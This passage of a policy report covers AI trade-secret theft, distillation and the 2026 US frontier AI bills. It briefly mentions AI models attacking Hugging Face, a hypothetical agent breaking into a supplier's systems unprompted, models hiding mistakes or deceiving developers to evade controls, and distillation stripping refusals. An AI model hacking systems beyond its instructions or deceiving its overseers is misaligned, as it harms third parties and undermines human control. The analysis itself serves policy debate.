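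American courts also have little power over people who profit from a theft abroad. Congress tried to address this with the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of trade secrets. The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In October the government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that had backed Ding's company. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). This could worry Chinese investors, but mainly those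 who hope to raise American money.

Trade-secret law protects particular secrets, but an engineer who changes jobs may still use her general skill and experience. California, where most American frontier developers are based, also generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

### How distillation works

In distillation, one model (the "student") learns from the answers of a stronger one (the "teacher"). A company writes many questions, sends them to the teacher and keeps the best answers. It then trains the student to produce those answers.

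The student learns by predicting the teacher's answers piece by piece. Suppose the teacher's next word is "therefore" and the student gave it a probability of 1%. A common measure of the student's error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 4.6. If training raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to about 0.7. Repeating this over millions of answers teaches the student to solve problems much as the teacher does.

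The student model learns only the abilities that show up in the teacher model's answers, and it does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training data. The company doing the copying can also leave out every answer in which the teacher refuses a request, so the abilities may transfer without the safeguards.

Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a test that compared distillation from its reasoning model, R1, with reinforcement learning. It trained one copy of a smaller open model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems correctly, and that copy solved 47% of the problems from a difficult American mathematics contest. It trained another copy on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers, and that copy solved 72.6%. R1 itself solved 79.8%. The distilled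 copy therefore did much better than the one trained by reinforcement learning alone, though it still scored below R1.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a think tank that favours a tough policy towards China, describes American companies' accusations that Chinese companies copied from their models. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft accused it of copying from ChatGPT. OpenAI repeated the accusation to a congressional committee in February 2026. That month Anthropic also accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

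Those figures are large for a customer but small for a training run. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million answers would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain the model underlying R1. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $240,000. Distillation is therefore a very cheap way to improve a model, but only for a company that already has a good one.

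DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. In material published with a 2025 article in *Nature*, it wrote that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's answers in the final stage of pretraining, although web pages in its data contained many of them. This is plausible, since chatbots' answers are now common on the web, but it does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts.

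Nobody has publicly shown how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying. DeepSeek also had resources and ideas of its own. It reported spending $5.6 million on computing for one final training run, but that figure left out earlier research, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), attributes DeepSeek's success at least partly to better methods. Distillation probably helps a company follow the leaders more closely and cheaply than it could alone. There is weaker evidence that Chinese developers would fall far behind if the copying stopped.

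### Attempts to stop the copying

A single developer may struggle to spot distillation, because a rival can spread its questions across thousands of accounts and several American companies. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum and report on it publicly. FDD called this a strong first step but expected antitrust law to hamper the sharing, partly because the companies might have to share data about their users.

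The government has mostly offered information and diplomatic pressure. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where AI companies and officials could exchange warnings, but by February 2026 it had no timetable for it. The State Department then raised the copying with foreign governments, according to Collins's *Extraction and distillation*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory that gave every developer some of the same help.

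FDD wants Congress to extend the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity warnings so that it explicitly covers AI companies. The Schiff–Banks bill of July 2026 would also protect some information sharing. Neither change would make copying itself easier to punish. A developer can sue a customer who breaks its terms of service but would have trouble collecting damages in China. Trade-secret law is also hard to apply, because the developer willingly sends its model's answers to anyone who pays.

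Companies can also make copying harder by checking who their customers are, limiting how much each account can ask, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model to imitate the first. But hiding the reasoning also keeps it from outside researchers, who read it for signs that a model is deceiving its users.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

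RAND defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as a better architecture or a way of cleaning data, improve training. Others improve a model after its initial training, or let it run faster and more cheaply. The definition excludes model weights, raw data and chips.

These methods are valuable because they substitute for extra hardware. For language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a company whose methods are 16 months out of date needs four times as much computing power as the leader to get the same result.

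Some of the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have given it away at a party or in an overheard phone call. Stealing a model's weights requires moving terabytes out of a guarded system, but someone after a training method may only need to take a researcher to lunch, read a screen over her shoulder or listen to a careless conference talk. The method may also appear in code, documents and chat messages, and dozens of people may know it. Customers can infer some methods from how a product behaves.

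RAND consulted 20 experts, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain a company's insights, in nine categories. The experts rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, and firewalls do little to prevent either.

The study sets out five security levels for insights, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. A company must first protect its weights to the appropriate level and then add the measures for insights.

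| Level for insights | Main measures | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ordinary good security, with access for people who need it | Small |
| 3 | Formal classification of secrets, monitoring for insider threats, divided networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but probably manageable for a normal company |
| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded sites, government-style vetting, limits on travel, remote work and communication | Changes how the company operates, and may require government help |

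The main principle from level 2 upwards is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. It would have given only limited protection against Ding, because Google already restricted the files to staff whose work required them, and he was one of those staff. Smaller compartments might have left him with less to take.

### What secrecy costs

Suppose a safety researcher notices that a new model has started to hide its mistakes. The cause may be a reward that another team introduced during training. In an open company she can read that team's notes the same day, but in a compartmentalised one she may not know that the reward exists, and so cannot ask for permission to see it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because protecting insights means restricting people's conversations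 and documents as well as a set of files.

Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. A good score on a safety test means less if the developer trained the model on similar tests, and the evaluator can learn that only by asking about the training. The developer could refuse to answer by saying its training methods are secret. The refusal might be sincere, which would make it harder to challenge.

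Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But few binding rules cover frontier AI, so a reckless training method may be legal, and an employee who reports it may not have immunity. The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois law cover some legal but dangerous conduct, though only for certain employees. Congress could extend the federal immunity to reports of serious danger.

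Openness has direct benefits for safety too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. RAND points out that a company that stole this method before publication could have made every later model more useful and better aligned. Publication gave every developer that benefit, including those least likely to have invented the method. RAND takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret, and says it is highly contested whether spreading general improvements is good or bad for society.

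Restrictions on foreign staff could do the most harm. A ban on Chinese employees would have stopped Ding, who is a Chinese national, but foreign-born people make up a large share of the technical staff at American developers, and nearly all of them have stolen nothing. A ban would also send expertise abroad. In 1950 the US government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme. Google could have caught Ding earlier by examining unusual uploads by any employee, regardless of nationality.

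### Whether guarding the weights is still worthwhile

Even if training methods leak, protecting a model's weights can still be worth heavy spending, because some thieves could use the weights but not the methods. A terrorist group or criminal gang could run a stolen model on rented chips but could do little with a better training method, because it has no data centre, data or research staff. Guarding the weights prevents most of the harm from theft by such groups.

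A rival state has those resources, so it can use both stolen methods and stolen weights. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American leader's computing power, and its methods are 16 months out of date, which puts it behind by another factor of 4. Its effective computing power is then a fortieth of the leader's. If it steals the leader's methods, the gap shrinks to a factor of 10, and its future models benefit too. If it steals the weights, it has the leader's current model immediately, but its ability to build the next one improves much less. Losing the weights is therefore worse this year, though losing the methods may be worse over several years.

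This weakens the case for spending everything on protecting the weights, but protecting them is still useful. Someone with access to the weights can work out some of the methods used to create them, so protecting the weights partly protects the methods too. A stolen model could also help the thief do research and find new methods.

Companies could limit the drawbacks of secrecy by being selective about what they protect. An isolated building might be justified for a method that could preserve a large advantage for years or that makes it much easier to build a weapon, but not for one that rivals will probably discover within weeks. Anything a developer learns about making models safe should normally not be kept secret, since the developer is better off if its rivals use it too.

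## The bills before Congress and how they could be steered

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government block a dangerous model and would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress has passed none of them. Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto any that pass, so supporters will have to bargain over the final text.

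### What the three bills would do

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that the bills share a basic structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block the dangerous ones. The table shows each bill's main features.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
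|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
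| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Limits on pace | No direct limits | No direct limits | Limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to the companies. Its original version, from July, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The revised version still relies on outside verifiers but gives them no binding federal safety standard to apply.

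Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would create a licensing system under which developers would need the government's approval to release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does without a statute.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power. Its evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that developers would have to write safety frameworks, report incidents and face civil penalties for violations.

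Theft gets much less attention. Neither the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act nor Transformer's comparison of the bills mentions a minimum level of security for model weights. The government's standards under the SAFE AI Act might include one, but a future Commerce Secretary could leave it out.

### One model under each bill

Suppose one of the bills is fully in force by 2029. A developer trains a model from January to May, wants to use it for internal research from then on, and plans to start selling it in September.

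During training, only the SAFE AI Act could directly limit how fast the developer moves. In May, it would also require government evaluators to test the model before the developer could use it internally. The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, so the developer could probably start using the model internally without approval. The same is probably true under the FRONTIER Act, unless officials decide to block the model. Under either bill, the model could help design its successor for four months before it needed approval from anyone outside the company.

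In September, the MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval, while the FRONTIER Act would let it go ahead unless the government intervened. This difference matters most if the regulator is short of staff, because delays would keep a safe model off the market under the MONITOR Act and might allow the release of a dangerous one under the FRONTIER Act. Under the SAFE AI Act, the model would have to meet the government's standards, and the Commerce Secretary could still stop the release.

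In November, an agent running on the model breaks into a supplier's computers, although nobody told it to. The SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable to the supplier. Under the other two bills, the supplier would probably have to rely on existing law, as the people suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack are doing.

### The first proposed limits on pace

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with pacing. It would let CAISI require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing their models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

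CAISI might, for example, limit how much a company's score on a set of tests could rise in a year, or the share of its computing power it uses for capabilities research. Both limits would face the measurement and auditing problems that the July letter on pacing left unsolved.

The wording also seems to let each company set its own limit. If CAISI had to accept these limits, a developer in a hurry could choose one it would never reach. Congress could prevent this by letting CAISI reject or tighten a proposed limit.

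A legal limit would bind every developer in the United States, without the antitrust risk of a voluntary agreement. It would not bind Chinese developers, so many Republicans will probably oppose it unless other countries accept a similar one.

A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, could prepare for such limits. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill responds directly to the July letter. It would not slow AI developers down, but CAISI would need these measurements to set a sensible limit.

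### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act changed a lot in six months. It began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* found that the draft could preempt the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois but would leave many other laws in place, such as rules on companion chatbots.

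Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reported that the consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal" because it would take tools away from the states and rely on federal tests that did not yet exist.

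Obernolte and Trahan introduced a much shorter bill, the first FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) says the bill would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, endorsed the narrower bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

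Republican sponsors valued the bill for its uniform national standards, which were meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. The change makes the bill easier for Democrats to support, but because of it Trahan may have lost the Republican partner she needs to get the bill past Trump.

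### The rival proposals

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for an AI law on 7 October. They include mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). Her framework is less detailed than the three bills, but her party will control the Senate from January, so she may have more influence over the law's text than most of the bills' sponsors have.

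The AI Kill Switch Act, which addresses a narrower problem, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A kill switch would help only if someone noticed the danger in time, and it would not stop a stolen copy running on a thief's computers.

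Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who are from opposite parties, want the government to test models partly so that Congress can learn what rules it needs. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would set up a testing programme to provide "data-driven options" for managing AI's risks. Another Senate proposal, described in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements.

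The most drastic proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would ban AI that far surpasses human abilities, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. A ban on precursors is hard to write because it must cover systems approaching superintelligence but not useful products. That month, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which overlaps with what CAISI could do under the SAFE AI Act.

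### Changing the definitions

Most bills change in committee, where members can amend a definition without much publicity. Beyer has said the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are still seeking comments on the text, so outsiders can try to change it before it is introduced.

The computing threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Congress could fix this by also covering any model that matches the most capable ones, as the EU does. Developers might object that they can predict a model's computing needs but not its abilities. A reasonable compromise would be for a developer's duties to start when tests first show that its model qualifies.

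Revenue thresholds can create gaps too. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft defined frontier developers as companies with more than $50 million in gross revenue. The rules would not have covered a well-funded laboratory that had built a leading model but not yet sold anything.

FPF found that the June draft was broader than the state laws in other ways. The state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause mass harm in a single incident. The draft didn't limit its definition to a single incident, so it could have covered a series of smaller attacks. It also didn't require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident, which could have closed the gap in the state laws that lets a company stay silent about stolen weights until someone gets hurt. But unlike the state laws, the draft didn't cover cases in which a model deceives its developer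 to evade controls. Congress could combine the two definitions.

Lawmakers could also pass an amendment requiring developers to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours and to reach RAND's third security level by a fixed date. Developers of the most dangerous models would later have to reach the fourth level. This may be one of the easier changes to pass, since it appeals to people who worry about China as well as those who worry about AI itself.

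### The 18-month delay and the emergency power

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028. AI already does a fast-growing share of Anthropic's research, so they could take effect after the change they are meant to control has happened.

The regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write tests, but some duties don't depend on either. Large developers already report some incidents to California and write safety frameworks for California and the EU. Congress could make them send the same reports and frameworks to the Commerce Department within 60 or 90 days, and leave only the testing rules for later.

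The emergency power has the opposite problem, because it would start almost immediately. For about 18 months, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model without most of the tests and standards meant to guide such decisions. Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic similarly rested on no published standard, but the SAFE AI Act would at least give the Secretary explicit authority from Congress. Jacobs describes the power as limited to a "serious and immediate danger".

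Congress could further limit the Secretary's discretion by requiring a written explanation, a deadline for each order and a quick court hearing. The export law that Lutnick used exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from most ordinary court review, so any new AI law should state clearly that judges can review an order. The order could take effect before the hearing, with a judge reviewing it within days, so that the government can still act quickly in an emergency.

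Lawmakers might also change how the head of the regulator is appointed. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary appoints a new under secretary for AI security without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president appoints all the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Confirmation would let senators question the nominee about how she would use the office's power, though a long fight over the appointment could leave the office without a leader.

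### Trading preemption for stronger rules

The main concession that supporters of strict rules can offer the industry is federal preemption of state AI laws. Senate negotiators were discussing such a trade in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they were meeting a "duty of care" by taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

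Whether such a trade is good depends on what the states lose and when. California cannot block a model, so replacing its disclosure rules with a federal regulator that could block one might make people safer. But if preemption took effect immediately and the federal duties began 18 months later, developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime than they have now. Congress could avoid this by overriding a state rule only once an equivalent federal one is in force. It could also limit preemption to the subjects the federal law covers, such as audits, and leave child safety and consumer fraud to the states.

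Safety groups do not want that trade. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked the Senate on 16 September for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that lets states go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies.

### Using laws that Congress has to pass

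A proposal that cannot pass alone may pass as part of a larger bill. Sponsors often use the defence bill, because Congress passes one every year and few members want to vote against it. The Export Control Reform Act, which Lutnick used against Anthropic's models, became law in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. Congressional leaders negotiate the final text largely in private, so the sponsors of an AI provision need the leaders' agreement more than they need a majority for the provision itself. A president could block the provision only by vetoing the whole bill.

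Opponents of state AI laws have also tried attaching their proposals to bigger bills, which evidently does not save a proposal that enough members dislike. In 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws so that states would have to comply with it to receive certain broadband funding, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. This was partly meant to satisfy a Senate rule that keeps unrelated policies out of budget bills. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Republican leaders then tried to put preemption in the defence bill and gave up in December 2025.

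The method works better for small, widely supported provisions, such as funding for CAISI or a duty to report stolen model weights. Congress could also use a long-term renewal of the Defense Production Act to settle whether the president may demand regular reports from AI developers, as Biden did.

### Writing the standards at CAISI

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, many of the hardest decisions would remain, because someone would still have to define "unacceptably dangerous" by choosing the tests, the passing scores and how many attempts a tester gets. CAISI's technical staff could change these as models improve without waiting for another law, so companies and safety groups would have good reason to send experts to help.

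Developers would have an advantage in this work because they know their models best. A company might propose a test that its own model passes easily. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing its reasons, inviting outside criticism and keeping some test questions secret.

CAISI would also need more money. Reviewing OpenAI's proposal for federal evaluations, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that a testing requirement binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with each release. A House Science Committee bill (2026) could help by having the Commerce Department establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of becoming law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did not mention CAISI, so Congress would have to decide whether the two offices should share the work or merge.

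### The case for markets, courts and states

People who prefer markets object most to licensing, because they expect it to cause delays and regulatory capture. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, expects any fixed set of rules to fall behind the technology. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he supported the July FRONTIER Act because it would create "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for results.

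But such verifiers could compete by being lenient if developers choose and pay them. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments. A regulator could assign verifiers to companies instead, but there would still be very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. The argument seems convincing for such a small group, if the government can hire good testers.

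Other proposals would rely on lawsuits. A House Democrat published a draft bill in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability has an advantage over licensing because officials don't have to predict which models will cause harm. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to prevent it, and can draw on information that regulators may never see.

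But a court can act only after someone has been hurt, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. Victims may also struggle to prove which model attacked them. Liability therefore works better for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face than for a pandemic or a permanent loss of control. The SAFE AI Act sensibly combines liability with testing, but Congress would have to define an "unintended" action carefully, or a developer might have to pay for an attack that a customer deliberately set up.

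Supporters of state law worry that Congress would replace it with something weaker. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The three current bills largely meet this objection by leaving stronger state laws in place. Industry can object that this adds federal rules without removing any state ones. Companies with billions of dollars in revenue can afford the added cost, and Congress could reduce it by letting them send the same report to every authority. States also cannot oversee AI alone, because they have little access to classified intelligence and cannot negotiate with China.

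### Who is pushing, and what the elections changed

So far, the text of the bills favors the safety groups that signed the September letter. All three bills require evaluations by someone other than the developer and let states go further. Only the SAFE AI Act clearly meets the groups' demand for binding federal safety standards. The break-ins probably helped the groups as much as their lobbying did, since Jacobs and other sponsors cite the break-ins as a reason to act.

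All three bills would let the government block a model, which Anthropic proposed in June and OpenAI did not. But the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on private evaluators, as OpenAI proposed.

Both sides also spent heavily on campaigns. Leading the Future, a political group that favours a light national standard over state rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025, with large contributions from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that the industry's groups did poorly in November and the safety groups did well, although AI seemed to decide few races other than some local ones. It also argues that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

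The 2026 midterms gave Congress a weaker mandate for frontier AI rules than they might seem to. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The new Congress could easily pass laws on those subjects and leave catastrophic risks for later. It could also address both in one bill, since a member who cares mainly about chatbots might then vote for model testing too.

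Congress did little in 2026 despite the public concern. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan and Beyer urged House leaders in September to act immediately. From January, Democrats will control the committees and decide which bills get a vote, which removes one obstacle.

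Trump remains the biggest obstacle. He continued to oppose federal AI legislation after signing the September accord, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act therefore matters beyond her own vote, because it makes backing the bill somewhat easier politically for other Republicans. The sponsors also have little time left. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and they will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.
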